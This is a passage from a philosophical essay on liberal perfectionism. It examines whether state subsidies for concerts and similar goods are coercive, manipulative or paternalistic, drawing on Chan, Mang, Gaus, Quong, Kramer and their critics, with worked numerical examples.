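Besides avoiding comprehensive doctrines, Chan's perfectionism is non-coercive, so it promotes good lives without forcing anyone to live one. He also called it mixed, because the state must weigh the promotion of good lives against other values and may decide that they matter more. He called it multicentred because the state need not be the main agent that helps people live well. Families, clubs, churches and charities already do much of this, and the state complements them.

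Chan meant these features to answer a practical fear as well as the charge of illegitimacy. Neutralists had argued that a state can promote a contested ideal only by oppression, which would make citizens intolerant of one another and their society unstable. That fear is reasonable when a state imposes one religion, but it is hard to see how a grant to a chess club would have these effects, especially if the government would cut the grant to pay for something more urgent, such as hospital repairs.

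The multicentred feature also limits the reasons for involving the state. Kymlicka wanted to leave such work to civil society, but moderate perfectionists reply that voluntary associations often fall short. Mang, drawing on Chan, concedes that the state need not act where civil society is providing a good effectively. Where it isn't, the state, which has more money and power than any charity, can provide the good itself or help private groups do so.

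According to de Araujo and colleagues, Steven Wall found a more specific reason in Rawls's own work. Rawls's Aristotelian principle is that people generally enjoy exercising their abilities, and enjoy it more as those abilities become more developed and complex. Rawls also noticed that training costs money and involves risks, which can discourage people from developing a talent. Wall inferred that the state may help when the costs are too high for individuals and neither civil society nor business covers them. He thought this especially important in childhood. A ten-year-old who has never held a cello doesn't know that she would want lessons, so she can't apply to a charity for them.

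These reasons depend on local facts. The premise that football is good for people gives a council no reason to subsidise a club that fills its stadium every week, but an equally modest premise about music may be enough to justify subsidising a town's only orchestra when it is about to close. Moderate perfectionists therefore have to justify each programme separately. This suits their reliance on piecemeal judgments but makes it hard to predict which programmes they can justify.

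### Close relationships enrich a life

Chan argued that there is little reasonable disagreement about whether the agency and prudential goods are good, though people may differ about how much weight to give each. He added that neutralists also rely on substantive values, such as autonomy, equality and respect between persons. Two liberals who agree that fairness matters can still disagree about whether the top rate of income tax should be 40 or 60 percent, but neither concludes that the state must stop enforcing fairness. If disagreement about weight doesn't disqualify fairness as a reason for policy, it is hard to see why it should disqualify friendship or knowledge.

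The judgment that close relationships enrich a life is a favourable case for this claim. Mang supports the judgment with ordinary observations. Time with friends is one of the best remedies for loneliness or depression. Good news is better when we can share it. People who care about us help us do things we couldn't do alone, and most of us also value them for their own sake.

A hermit, for example, may be better off alone, so Mang claims only that relationships contribute to the good life of "most, if not all, people". This is still a claim about what is good for people, and an opinion poll could not establish it because people may be wrong about what is good for them. Mang also requires such judgments to be both sound and widely accepted. Officials who appeal to a popular racial prejudice rely on a judgment that is widely accepted but unsound, and Mang thinks they fail to respect citizens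 as rational persons.

The qualification makes the claim much harder to deny, since even the hermit can admit that most people need friends. It also creates a problem, because the state taxes the hermit along with everyone else. Collis Tahzib has pressed moderate perfectionists to explain what makes a denial unreasonable, and Wall (2014), in *Review of Chan, Confucian Perfectionism*, doubts that such general values can guide policy on their own. Still, a town that opens a community centre so that isolated people can meet is acting on a premise that most citizens would readily accept. Neutralists therefore cannot base an objection to the centre on deep disagreement about whether friendship is worth having.

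Local comparisons are much less useful to policymakers. Officials can know that one life is better than another without knowing that the first is good or the second bad, just as one hotel can be better than another when neither is worth staying in. Governments also cannot subsidise a whole life, only parts of one, such as music lessons. The addict's life is also worse than a life of gardening and card games, so the comparison gives officials no reason to fund music instead of gardens. They could appeal directly to the judgment that music is valuable, or that addiction does serious harm, but then they wouldn't need the comparison.

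### Concerts ahead of football

Now suppose the council has 1,000,000 to spend on either concert tickets or football tickets. Everybody in the city agrees that both music and football are good for people. Spending the money on concerts would lead to 10,000 extra visits, while spending it on football would lead to 25,000. If the council's only aim is to enrich residents' lives and it still chooses concerts, it must think that an extra visit to a concert does, on average, more than two and a half times as much good as an extra visit to a match. That conclusion doesn't follow from the agreement that both are good.

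Chan allowed for disagreement about the weight of different goods, but a government must give them weights when it sets a budget. His local comparison doesn't help, because it was convincing only when one of the two people had lost almost everything that makes a life worthwhile. A football fan with a job and a family isn't in that position. Saying he would be better off at a concert is much closer to the sweeping rankings that Chan wanted to keep out of politics.

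Mang separates two kinds of disagreement. People may accept that Chinese and Western painting both have value while disagreeing about which has more, or they may disagree about whether something, such as postmodern art, has any value at all. He thinks the second kind is rarer, because few people would confidently say that jazz or table tennis has no value for anyone. When it happens, he suggests going back to what makes art valuable in general. Someone who sees no point in postmodern art might accept that art can give insight into the human condition or call a community's dominant worldview into question, and then consider whether postmodern works do either. That person may still think they don't, but will at least be using the same criteria as the council.

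When people disagree about which good is more valuable, Mang recommends supporting many goods instead of picking a winner. This is sensible, but the council still has to decide how much each will get. An even split between concerts and football looks impartial, but the council has to revise it if a chess club applies. If concerts, football and chess then get a third each, the brass band may ask why it has to share the concert money when chess has a third to itself.

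Mang anticipates some of this. He would give the decision to bodies whose members the state does not choose, or to independent organisations. He advises their members not to rely heavily on their own opinions of intrinsic value. They could consider attendance, or which activities would disappear without help. Such criteria may produce a budget that everyone can accept, but they leave out the council's original reason for favouring concerts. If the councillors want to favour music because they believe it is better for people than football, moderate perfectionism gives them little support.

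Mang's argument about solitude shows how the state can choose between goods without ranking the goods themselves. If it has to choose between promoting relationships and promoting solitude, Mang thinks it should choose relationships, because they have considerable value for most citizens, while solitude has comparable value for far fewer. This does not imply that solitude is inferior, and a hermit may be right to prefer it. The same reasoning might well favour football over concerts, which would disappoint perfectionists who hoped to protect difficult art from popular taste.

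### Agreeing on how to decide

Citizens who disagree about a policy, such as how to spend public money, might still all have reason to accept a principle or procedure for settling the matter. Chan discusses this idea as higher-order unanimity, and Thomas Nagel used it in *Equality and Partiality* (1991) to support neutrality. Nagel thought such agreement was possible for many ordinary disagreements, but not for religious ones. A believer could not reasonably accept a rule that lets the majority impose its faith, because she would lose too much if she were in the minority.

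Chan concluded that Nagel's reasoning "can thus be turned into a defense of state perfectionism." The argument is that people lose little when they are outvoted on gentle measures. A resident who wanted cheaper football pays 10 towards concerts she won't attend, but she can still go to every match, and next year's council may side with her. In return, she lives under an arrangement that can preserve things she cares about but could not preserve alone. She accepts defeats over roads and parks on much the same terms.

 

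Most cultural budgets could therefore be acceptable to the people who lose the vote, as long as different people lose each time. But if 70 percent of residents vote for concerts every year, football never gets any money. A procedure that football fans have reason to accept would have to protect them, perhaps by reserving part of the budget or by making the two groups take turns.

Mang counts Thaddeus Metz among the neutralists and reports that Metz, like Waldron, treated perfectionism as inherently unfair in "Respect for Persons and Perfectionist Politics" (2001), even if the state takes turns in what it favours. Both thought it would be absurd and wrong for a state to promote one religion this year and another the next. Believers do not want a government to endorse their religion in turn with a rival one.

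Mang replies that religions are a special case, because someone who accepts one usually thinks the others false, whereas a council can support music in spring and football in autumn without contradicting itself. He is right about the council, but music and football still compete for money, so the question of fair shares remains even though nobody has to deny that either is good.

He answers that question by judging the whole set of programmes together. He compares it to college fees, which may fund both interview workshops that are useless to students heading for further study and scholarships that help only those students. Suppose a city runs community clubs, concerts, libraries and parks, and each programme costs every resident 10. A hermit gets nothing from the clubs, but values the concerts at 14, the libraries at 20 and the parks at 16. He pays 40 for benefits he values at 50, so he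 gains 10 overall.

The hermit can point out that he would be 20 better off if the city dropped the clubs. The whole set may be fair to him yet give him no reason of his own to pay for the clubs. Mang claims only that moderate perfectionism need not be unfair to any particular group. He suggests tax cuts or other benefits for minorities whom a government cannot otherwise avoid treating seriously unfairly. To justify the clubs themselves, he has to say why the hermit should pay for something that benefits other people.

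### Whether taxation makes gentle support coercive

Metz also raised the problem of compulsory taxation, but he conceded that gentle measures involve so much less coercion than older forms of perfectionism that they avoid "charges of constant meddling in people's lives". Gerald Gaus thought that even this smaller amount of coercion had to be justified, and that hardly any perfectionist policy could meet that requirement.

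Mang reconstructs the argument from Gaus's "Liberal Neutrality: A Compelling and Radical Principle" (2003) and a later essay. Coercing a person without a moral justification is wrong. Persons are morally free, meaning that none is under another's moral authority, and they are equal participants in morality. An official therefore can't justify coercion by standards that only he accepts. The people he coerces must be able to see the justification as valid from their own point of view, and it must not favour some reasonable citizens' values over others'. Gaus concluded that a law or policy is justified only if every rational and reflective citizen has conclusive reason to accept it.

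Gaus's requirement of public justification applies to the concert subsidy as much as to a ban, because the state imprisons people who refuse to pay their taxes. A resident who values music may still rationally prefer to spend the money on something else, so her reason to accept the subsidy isn't conclusive. The requirement resembles Wicksell's rule of unanimous consent, but it depends on the reasons people have rather than on how they vote.

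Gaus later allowed citizens to support a policy for different reasons, including perfectionist ones. A believer might want to protect a forest because God made it, and a biologist because of the species in it. This version still almost always rules out perfectionist policies, as Mang notes, because each reasonable citizen can block a policy that she has no sufficient reason of her own to accept.

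The requirement also threatens policies that have nothing to do with perfectionism. Pacifists pay for the army, and believers in minimal government pay for other people's pensions. Gaus acknowledges in his title that his principle is radical. Anyone who objects to arts subsidies but wants to keep pensions needs a reason besides the coerciveness of taxation. The most likely one is that the subsidies depend on a judgment about the good life, which returns the objection to the shared-grounds claim.

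Mang uses two cases to show why it matters that tax-funded support is only indirectly coercive. In the first, the state promotes art by making every citizen attend classes five times a week for three years, and imprisons those who refuse. In the second, it spends a small part of its tax revenue on museums and voluntary classes, and imprisons those who refuse to pay their taxes. John, an adult who rightly thinks that art has no value for him, lives under both policies. The compulsory classes take over a large part of his week, while the tax-funded policy leaves him free to live as he likes and only adds one more purpose to a fund that the state already collects for many others.

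Mang thinks there is a very good case for indirect coercion if the state uses tax money to promote every citizen's welfare in a reasonably fair way and each type of policy is of considerable and undeniable importance to public welfare. He suggests that Finland could probably meet both conditions, while the Russian government, which he describes as authoritarian and corrupt, hardly could. He argues that John should pay for art that benefits others because its importance to most people is a reason for anyone to support it, whether or not they benefit. John's basic rights still protect him from the compulsory classes.

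The two cases show that a tax can be far less intrusive than a command, but the point about adding a purpose to an existing fund is weaker. In the city that taxes each resident 10 specifically for concerts, John would keep the 10 if the council dropped the scheme. Even if the council would have collected the money anyway, it could have spent it on something he values.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on how strong a justification John can demand. If he can demand only a good reason that doesn't rest on a sectarian doctrine, his neighbours' welfare may well be enough, at least for a modest sum. That reason does not meet Gaus's standard, because John can recognise it and still rationally give more weight to his own plans for the money. In his 2015 thesis, Mang argued that people can reasonably reject the demand for public justification itself.

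## 2011: Quong's argument that subsidies manipulate

Jonathan Quong's first objection to gentle perfectionism does not depend on public justification. In *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011), he defends a version of Rawls's political liberalism and argues that the policies favoured by perfectionist liberals manipulate citizens, that most of these policies are paternalistic, and that they are illegitimate. The manipulation charge is mainly against Joseph Raz, who wanted the state to encourage good pursuits with subsidies but not threats, and defended both positions by appealing to autonomy. Quong argues that autonomy cannot support both. Jeremy Waldron had complained in 1989 that subsidies steer people, but Quong supplied a test for when steering becomes manipulation.

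### The dilemma for Raz

*In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism* (Colburn 2012) uses Quong's reconstruction of Raz's objection that prison takes away good options along with bad ones. In this reconstruction, the objection's moral premise is that we should not reduce people's ability to choose good things autonomously in order to stop them from choosing badly. The factual premise is that the state has no practical way to coerce people out of bad options without reducing that ability.

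Quong thinks this makes a basic liberty depend too much on the tools a government happens to have. In his interview with Marshall, he imagined a government that hypnotises people so that they never consider bad options, such as watching Michael Bay films. Nobody goes to prison and every good option remains available. Most liberals would be appalled, but the two premises don't rule out the hypnosis.

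Raz's other argument, that coercion and manipulation both violate a person's independence, does. Quong replies that it rules out too much for Raz's purposes. He set out the steps again in a 2014 symposium on his book in Filozofija i društvo (2014), a Belgrade philosophy journal. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. People cannot pursue the good autonomously unless they are independent.
2. Coercion and manipulation both undermine independence.
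3. Subsidies, taxes on bad habits and similar incentives are manipulative.
4. Therefore, if autonomy forbids the state to coerce people into living better, it also forbids these incentives.

Raz could avoid the conclusion by allowing some manipulation for the sake of good lives. But then he would have to explain why the state may not also use some coercion, and Quong thinks Raz's theory would no longer be liberal if it allowed coercion. Colburn calls this the Perfectionist's Dilemma.

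The third step is the one that needs defending, because manipulation in everyday speech usually involves lies, guilt or some other trick, and a city that advertises cheap concert tickets isn't tricking anyone.

### Nozick's test

Quong took his account of manipulation from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion", which is partly about how threats differ from offers. According to Nozick, a person who acts because of a threat is subject to someone else's will, while a person who acts because of an offer is not. If a neighbour offers you 50 to paint her fence, you may be glad she asked. If she says she will poison your dog unless you paint it, you will wish she hadn't come. Both the offer and the threat change your situation to get you to paint, but you would not have chosen to be in the situation the threat created.

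On Quong's version of the test, someone manipulates you if they deliberately change your situation so that you choose what you otherwise would not, and you would rationally have preferred the earlier situation. He adds that the earlier situation must have been morally acceptable.

Quong judges the subsidy together with the tax that funds it. The discount by itself looks like an offer, since someone who dislikes concerts loses nothing when tickets become cheaper, but the city's residents pay for it through their taxes. Quong therefore compares an earlier situation, in which residents keep all their money and concerts cost the full price, with a later one, in which they have less money and concerts are cheaper. He says that citizens "must rationally disprefer" the later situation because it reduces the ways they can spend their own resources.

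Steven Wall's imaginary arts subsidy would pass this test because it is paid for by a lottery that no one has to play.

### Three residents and a concert

We can use the city's concert subsidy to check Quong's claim about what citizens must prefer. The figures are hypothetical and don't come from Quong. The city taxes every resident 10 and cuts the ticket price from 40 to 20. Suppose each resident would buy at most one ticket and values any money not spent on it at face value. Tom values a concert at 0, Ruth at 25 and Helen at 50.

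| Resident | Before the policy | After the policy | Net change | New choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | Stays at home: 0 | Stays at home: −10 | −10 | No |
| Ruth | Stays at home: 0 | Attends: 25 − 20 − 10 = −5 | −5 | Yes |
| Helen | Attends: 50 − 40 = 10 | Attends: 50 − 20 − 10 = 20 | +10 | No |

Only Ruth both changes her choice and ends up worse off, so only she meets the test. She loses 10 when the city taxes her and can recover half of that by doing what the city wants, which has something in common with a threat.

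Tom loses the most but doesn't go to any concerts. The city may have hoped to tempt him, and since Quong's 2014 definition uses the word "attempt", Tom could complain of a failed attempt to manipulate him. His more obvious grievance is that he is paying for other people's concerts, and he would have it even if the city didn't care how he spent his evenings.

At these prices, the test applies to residents who value a concert at 20 to 30. Someone who values it at 35 also goes only because of the discount, but for him the tax and discount together are a welcome offer, since they leave him 5 better off.

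Quong's claim that citizens must prefer to keep the money is therefore false of Helen, and his reason for it doesn't apply to her. Suppose she has 100 to spend. Before the policy, she could spend all 100 on other things, or go to a concert and have 60 left for other things. Now she can spend 90 on other things, or go to a concert and have 70 left. She has lost the option of spending 100 on other things, but she prefers the option she has gained, a concert with 70 left over.

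Quong could fall back on a claim about the residents as a group. If 50,000 of the city's 100,000 residents are like Tom, 10,000 are like Ruth and 40,000 are like Helen, the losers lose 550,000 and the winners gain 400,000. The net loss is 150,000, because 10,000 people now attend concerts that cost 40 per person to provide and that they value at only 25. This is a reasonable complaint about waste, although a perfectionist will say that these people underestimate what music would do for them. But manipulation is done to individuals, and on these figures the city manipulates only one resident in ten.

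Quong's comparison with coercion is stronger than it first appears in cases like Ruth's. The city could produce the same gains and losses by abolishing the tax, selling tickets at 30 and charging a fine of 10 to everyone who stayed away. Tom would lose 10, Ruth would pay 30 for a concert she values at 25, and Helen would save 10 on her ticket. The 50,000 fines would cover the discount on the 50,000 tickets. Most liberals would object strongly to a fine for missing a concert. If they accept the subsidy, it can't be because of how much each resident gains or loses.

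A fine signals that Tom has broken a rule, while a tax bill that everyone receives does not. This difference may well be a good reason to prefer the subsidy. But Raz was concerned about the subjection of one person's will to another's, and Ruth would make the same decision at the same cost under either scheme.

### Coercion and responsibility

Quong admitted that someone might devise a conception of autonomy that treats coercion and subsidies differently, but he doubted that it would be coherent and plausible. Colburn offers a conception that rules out coercion more firmly than Raz's two premises do. In his view, an autonomous person must succeed in living by her own values and be responsible for that success, which means that she brought it about by her own free actions and properly gets the praise or blame for it. He argues that successful coercion always reduces this responsibility, and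 so damages autonomy even if the state blocks only bad options.

This argument answers the dilemma's claim that a Razian cannot oppose coercion on principle. It doesn't show that subsidies are acceptable, and Colburn favours something close to a state that is neutral about everything except autonomy. A defender of subsidies would have to add that they leave people's responsibility intact. This is plausible when we compare discounts with serious threats. We give someone credit for learning the cello even if she started because lessons were cheap, but we don't give a prisoner much credit for staying sober. It is less clear that a fine of 10 for missing a concert would leave Ruth less responsible for going than an equivalent discount would.

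### Whose money it was

The most important reply to Quong concerns his requirement that the earlier situation be morally acceptable. He needs some such requirement. Suppose a man has been living on money he was supposed to repay to a friend. She insists on repayment, partly because she hopes he will look for a job, and he starts looking. She changed his situation on purpose to get him to do something he wouldn't otherwise have done, and he preferred things as they were. But she didn't manipulate him, because he had no right to keep the money.

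Quong assumes that citizens start with just shares of resources. The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer pointed out at a 2013 conference on the book that this assumption begs the question against Raz. Billingham develops the same reply and credits Kramer with it. Raz would say that the situation before the tax was unjust if residents had not yet met their duty to provide one another with good options. According to Tomaštík and Baroš's *Perfekcionistická kritika liberalizmu verejného rozumu* (2023), Kramer's later book *Liberalism with Excellence* makes the stronger claim that the money rightfully belongs to the government, which is responsible for carrying out these duties. On this view, Ruth was 10 better off before the tax only because she had not yet paid what she owed.

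In *One Cheer for Autonomy-centered Perfectionism*, Kramer calls his defence of Raz "arm's-length". He is answering Quong's charge that Raz is inconsistent, which Quong can prove only from premises that Raz accepts. Raz does not accept that taxpayers may keep money needed to provide one another with options. Quong could have directly attacked the idea that they have a duty to provide these options, but Tomaštík and Baroš say that he doesn't. Even if that attack succeeded, it would show that Raz was mistaken about what we owe one another, not that he had contradicted himself.

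Tomaštík and Baroš also argue that starting from what taxpayers would do with their own money has unacceptable results. Someone who lives in the capital might never choose to pay for a village school, but few people think taxing her for one is illegitimate. This objection is weaker, because Quong can reply that justice requires the school, so a situation in which she keeps the money and the village children go untaught isn't morally acceptable. The government also isn't trying to get her to do anything other than pay. But his reply would make it even clearer that nobody can apply the test without first deciding what justice requires.

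Kramer and Billingham's reply has limits too. Billingham accepts that if people would have adequate options without state support, the situation before the subsidies was just and the subsidies would be manipulative. So perfectionists must explain why state support is needed, which is the subject of Quong's next objection. Raz's duty also covers only as much support as is needed. If a tax of 3 per resident would keep the orchestra going, but the city charges 10 to fill more seats, the duty covers only the first 3, and Ruth can still question the other 7.

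### Quong's answer in 2014

By the time Quong replied to his critics in the Belgrade journal, his definition explicitly required a morally acceptable starting point. He was answering Enes Kulenović, who had defended perfectionist subsidies in two ways.

Kulenović argued that the state can subsidize opera to keep it available to people who might want it, without aiming to get anyone to attend, because having the option makes us more autonomous whether or not we use it. Quong answered that many people manipulate others with the best of intentions, and that the state still deliberately puts citizens in a situation they would rather not be in.

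Quong is right that good motives don't excuse manipulation. A mother who lies to her teenage son to get him to the dentist is manipulating him, even though she means well. But Kulenović's point was about what the state is trying to make people do. If the city covers the orchestra's losses to keep it from disbanding, and doesn't care whether Ruth ever hears it, the city isn't trying to change her choice. Quong's remaining complaint is that she would rather not have paid, but people can say that about many taxes, and an unwelcome tax isn't manipulative for that reason alone. In practice, though, most councils that save an orchestra also hope more people will attend its concerts.

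Kulenović's other argument was that the existing distribution of wealth is unjust, and that subsidies help people who cannot afford valuable activities. Quong said the obvious remedy was to give those people the money they were owed. He suspected that officials who preferred to offer cheap tickets did so because they didn't trust the recipients to spend cash well.

Giving people cash is a good answer if the only injustice is that some have too little money. It doesn't answer Raz, who could say that the earlier situation was unjust even if everyone had a fair income, because people still lacked adequate options. Quong could respond that if people with fair incomes wanted an orchestra, they would pay for one. But that assumes people owe one another nothing further once incomes are fair, which Raz denies. Billingham finds the same assumption in the 2011 book, where Quong briefly considers a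 similar reply.

Quong therefore hasn't shown that Raz's support for subsidies contradicts his opposition to coercion. His objection applies only if people already have adequate options and just shares of resources. In that case, a subsidy that aims to change their choices manipulates those who change them but would rather have kept the money. A large subsidy may manipulate many people in this way, but usually others, like Helen, will be glad of it.

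The objection is stronger against taxes on disfavoured activities, such as the heavier tax on hunting that Raz suggested. Suppose a day's hunting costs 50 and the state adds a tax of 20. A hunter who values the day at 60 stops hunting and loses the 10 he would have gained. One who values it at 100 continues and is 20 worse off. Unless the state returns the revenue in some form, every hunter has reason to prefer the situation before the tax.

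The duty to provide options doesn't justify this tax, because the tax would succeed completely if it ended all hunting and raised no money. A perfectionist might instead say that the earlier situation was unacceptable because hunters were killing animals for fun. That argument is about the treatment of animals, so a neutralist who thought animals had a claim to protection could accept it without any view on whether hunting makes a person's life worse.

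## 2011: Quong's argument that subsidies are paternalistic, and the public goods reply

Raz's defenders answered the charge of manipulation by saying that people have a duty to provide one another with good options, and that a tax for the orchestra enforces part of that duty. This answer works only if good options would be scarce without the state, which Quong doubts. His second objection begins with a question that Billingham quotes: "Why is state action necessary at all in order to achieve perfectionist objectives?"

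Quong considers a society in which everyone already has a fair share of rights, opportunities and income. Concerts will survive there if enough people think they are worth the price. If the city wants to subsidize tickets to cut the price from 40 to 20, it has to explain what would go wrong without the subsidy. Quong thinks almost every explanation rests on the claim that residents would choose badly, and he thinks a state that acts on this claim treats adults like children.

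### The judgmental definition

Quong's definition of paternalism, which he repeated in Filozofija i društvo, has two clauses. Person A acts paternalistically toward person B when:

1. A tries to improve B's welfare, interests or values in some decision or situation that B faces, and
2. A's motive is a negative judgment about B's ability to handle it to B's own advantage, assuming that B has the relevant information.

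Billingham retells an example of Quong's. Suppose you have a conference paper to finish today and there is football on television. Your girlfriend offers to take you to your favourite restaurant if you finish the paper. She is trying to do you good, and she makes the offer because she doubts that you will resist the football without it. That is enough to make the offer paternalistic, even if you enjoy the dinner.

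She hasn't forced you to do anything or reduced your liberty. You can still watch football all day and eat at home, and you now have an extra option. But acts "don't have to be coercive to be paternalistic", as Quong told Marshall, even though most people associate paternalism with measures like seat-belt laws, which threaten a fine. So perfectionists don't answer him by pointing out that anyone may ignore a subsidy, because you could have ignored the dinner too.

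Because the definition depends on motives, the same offer can be paternalistic in one case and not in another. If your girlfriend promises dinner only because the paper is keeping you from spending time with her, she is pursuing her own interests and the offer is not paternalistic. If she is also motivated by doubts about your willpower, it is paternalistic, because Quong requires only that the low opinion be part of the reason.

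Quong's charge in 2014 was about the justifications for policies rather than the motives of the people who vote for them. He said that people justify almost all perfectionist policies partly by assuming that citizens left to themselves won't make the best choices. A perfectionist can therefore defend a city's concert subsidy by finding a better justification for it. Councillors may have voted for the subsidy for different reasons, and this defence of the policy doesn't extend to a councillor who did so because she thinks her neighbours have poor taste.

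### Advice, information, prices and prizes

The phrase about relevant information exempts much of what governments tell people. A man who doesn't know that a mushroom is poisonous may still be good at running his life. A city that publishes concert listings, or a leaflet on what hard drugs do to the body, can assume readers will use the facts sensibly. It would be different if officials kept sending the leaflet, with increasingly frightening photographs, to people who already knew its contents, because they expected those people to take the drugs anyway.

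Advice is harder to classify because it often combines information with urging. If a friend tells Ruth that tonight's soloist is the best she has heard in years, Ruth learns something she can use. If Ruth already knows this and the friend urges her to go because she thinks Ruth always wastes her evenings, the advice is mildly paternalistic. A ministry that recommends music over slot machines may likewise be reporting what it has found about their effects. Once everybody knows the findings, the ministry is more likely to be repeating its advice because it expects people to choose badly.

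A price cut gives people no information about the music, so any exemption for it must rest on other grounds. An orchestra might sell its last seats for 5 just to earn something from them, without any view about what is good for the buyers. A city might cut ticket prices to attract tourists, or to help a cleaner who would love to attend but can't afford it. The city does aim to benefit the cleaner, but it acts because her wages are low, not because it doubts her judgment. But if all the residents can afford the full price, and the city cuts it because it expects too many of them to choose something worse, the subsidy meets both clauses of the definition.

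Prizes vary in the same way. A committee can give a poet a medal for past work without assuming that she would otherwise have stopped writing. But a library that offers adults a prize for reading twenty novels in a year, because it expects them to watch television otherwise, makes the same kind of offer as the dinner offer, on a larger scale.

Quong also concedes that a state isn't acting paternalistically when it promotes artistic or scientific excellence for its own sake, since it isn't trying to improve anyone's life. Matthew Kramer later developed a version of perfectionism that aims to benefit people without steering them. According to *Liberal Perfectionism, Moral Integrity, and Self-Respect* (2018), he calls perfectionists "edificatory" if they want governments to make citizens' lives more wholesome, cultivated or autonomous. In his own "aspirational" version, governments would promote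 the conditions under which every citizen can have a warranted sense of self-respect. A city could fund an excellent orchestra for that purpose whether or not Ruth ever heard it.

### The answers a perfectionist might give

Most perfectionists do want to improve people's lives, so they need another answer to Quong's question. They might say that people don't know what they are missing. If people lack only a plain fact, such as the date of a concert, the city can put up a poster instead of subsidising tickets. But a woman who has never heard an orchestra can't learn what it is like from a leaflet, so a free ticket to her first concert might reasonably count as information. It is hard to say the same of her fifteenth, and if the city still claims that she doesn't appreciate what concerts could do for her, it is criticising her judgment.

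Some perfectionists will be willing to say that a concert is really worth 60 to Ruth, although she values it at only 25. This may be true, but it confirms Quong's suspicion that the subsidy is paternalistic, because the city is overruling Ruth's estimate of what is good for her.

Weakness of will seems a friendlier explanation. Perhaps many residents agree that an evening of music would be better for them than another on the sofa, but never get around to buying a ticket. The city would then be helping them follow their own priorities. But your girlfriend did the same when she offered dinner, since you also thought the paper mattered more than the football.

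It might make a difference if you had asked her to tempt you. The definition has no explicit exception for requests, but it would be natural to say that she was then carrying out your plan and not her own. Residents who voted for the subsidy to get themselves out of the house could similarly say that the city is carrying out their plan, but the city also taxes residents who voted against it, and they could not say this.

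### When the shares are unfair

Kulenović (2014), in *Defending perfectionism*, accuses Quong of "a bit of sleight of hand" because his question assumes fair shares, which no existing society has provided. Kulenović defends what he calls corrective perfectionism, which keeps valuable activities available and affordable where unequal incomes would otherwise restrict them to the rich. He thinks Quong can't refute this view by imagining the inequality away, since a critic of egalitarianism could just as well imagine a perfectly equal society and conclude that egalitarian policies were pointless.

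The comparison isn't quite fair to Quong. Egalitarians can agree that their policies should stop once everyone has a fair share, because fair shares are their aim. Most perfectionists want the state to promote good lives even when everyone has a fair share. Quong removes the unfairness from his example to find out what reason they would still have for wanting this.

Quong recommends giving poor people cash in our actual society, and he considers it paternalistic to prefer giving them services. Billingham finds this reply largely successful, and the city's budget supports it. With 1,000,000, the city could give 50 each to its 20,000 poorest residents. Subsidizing tickets instead saves every buyer 20, rich or poor, and gives nothing to a poor resident who dislikes concerts.

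Still, officials can have other reasons for preferring services to cash. A council may control a culture budget but have no power over wages or benefits. There are also things that nobody can buy on her own. A cleaner with an extra 50 can go to a concert, but she can't buy a park. *Public Goods and Social Justice* opposes compensating people only through individual benefits. It defends shared infrastructure, with parks as its main example, for reasons of solidarity, politics and decommodification (taking goods out of the market).

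### What makes paternalism wrong

Quong explains what is wrong with paternalism by appealing to the second moral power, which he describes as "the capacity to plan, revise, and rationally pursue a conception of the good". In his view, citizens are free and equal partly because they have this capacity. Someone who acts paternalistically toward an adult treats her as if she lacked it, at least in that situation, and so denies her standing as a person who can pursue her own good. She can complain of this even if the act benefits her. The concert subsidy leaves Helen 10 better off, but the council still slighted her if it adopted the subsidy because it didn't trust people like her to choose well.

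Quong told Marshall that paternalism is only presumptively wrong, so sufficiently compelling reasons can justify it. The presumption also doesn't cover younger children or people with very serious mental disabilities, who uncontroversially lack the ability in question. The state can therefore subsidise cello lessons for Wall's ten-year-old, who has never held a cello, without insulting her.

Given these limits, a perfectionist can still defend some paternalism, even toward adults. A tax of 10 is a small burden. If the concerts really did spare thousands of people lonely evenings, the council could admit that it was being paternalistic and argue that the benefits were worth it. Other critics reject Quong's explanation of why paternalism is wrong. For example, *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?* (Sládeček 2024) defends two rival explanations that Quong had dismissed.

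Kramer argued in a 2015 article, "Paternalism, Perfectionism, and Public Goods", that supporters of subsidies don't have to deny anyone's capacities. Billingham explains that, on Kramer's view, they need only a view about people's dispositions, meaning what people tend to do under given conditions. A shopkeeper has to make similar guesses when she sets her prices, but nobody accuses her of thinking her customers incompetent. A discount works because customers can reason about their own good.

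Billingham replies that Kramer has misunderstood Quong, who uses "capacity" to include what Kramer calls a disposition. You are obviously capable of finishing your paper, but your girlfriend doubts that you will, and her offer is paternalistic because she acts on that doubt for your sake. The shopkeeper isn't being paternalistic, because she sets her prices for her own benefit.

Billingham is right about the definition of paternalism. Kramer's distinction is more useful against Quong's explanation of why paternalism is wrong, because being told that you can't run your life is much more insulting than being told that you will probably waste an afternoon. A council may fully recognise Ruth's ability to plan her life and still think she is making a mistake about concerts.

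### The free-rider exception

Quong accepts that the state can provide public goods without having a low opinion of anybody. One of his examples, according to Hume, is fireworks. Suppose a display costs 300,000 and each of the city's 100,000 residents would get 5 worth of pleasure from it, for a total of 500,000. Everyone can watch from a window whether or not they have paid. If Ruth donates 3, she is 3 poorer and has made almost no difference to whether the display takes place. So she keeps her money, everyone else does the same for the same reason, and the display doesn't take place.

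Ruth hasn't chosen badly, because it isn't, in Quong's words, "irrational or in any other way a mistake to free-ride" when you have no assurance that others will contribute. The city can therefore tax everyone 3 for the display without criticising anyone's judgment, and each resident will be 2 better off.

A council can tax residents to fund fireworks without assuming that they are poor judges of their own good, but the tax may then no longer be perfectionist. If the council acts because residents want fireworks and can't organise the payment themselves, a neutralist can accept its reason. The council acts as a perfectionist only if it funds the display because it thinks fireworks are good for people.

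The council may have both reasons, since residents and councillors may all think that fireworks are good. To tell them apart, we can ask what the council would do if well-informed residents valued the display at only 2 each, less than it costs. If the council would cancel it, it is acting on the residents' wishes. If it would go ahead for their benefit, it must think that they undervalue fireworks, which again implies a low opinion of their judgment.

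Public goods aren't always neutral either. Hume gives the example of a theocratic state whose public broadcaster shows only religious services. The broadcaster needn't exclude anyone, and one person's viewing doesn't prevent another's, but an atheist could still object to paying for it. So showing that something is a public good may answer the poor-judge claim without answering the shared-grounds claim.

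### Parks, bistros and a festival

Quong's main response to the public goods reply is that it rarely applies. Perfectionists usually want to subsidise performances, galleries, parks, literature, cultural sights, adult education and athletic events. Providers can charge for all of these, and often do. A person who wants to hear an opera can buy a ticket, so the state doesn't need to tax her neighbours to prevent free riding.

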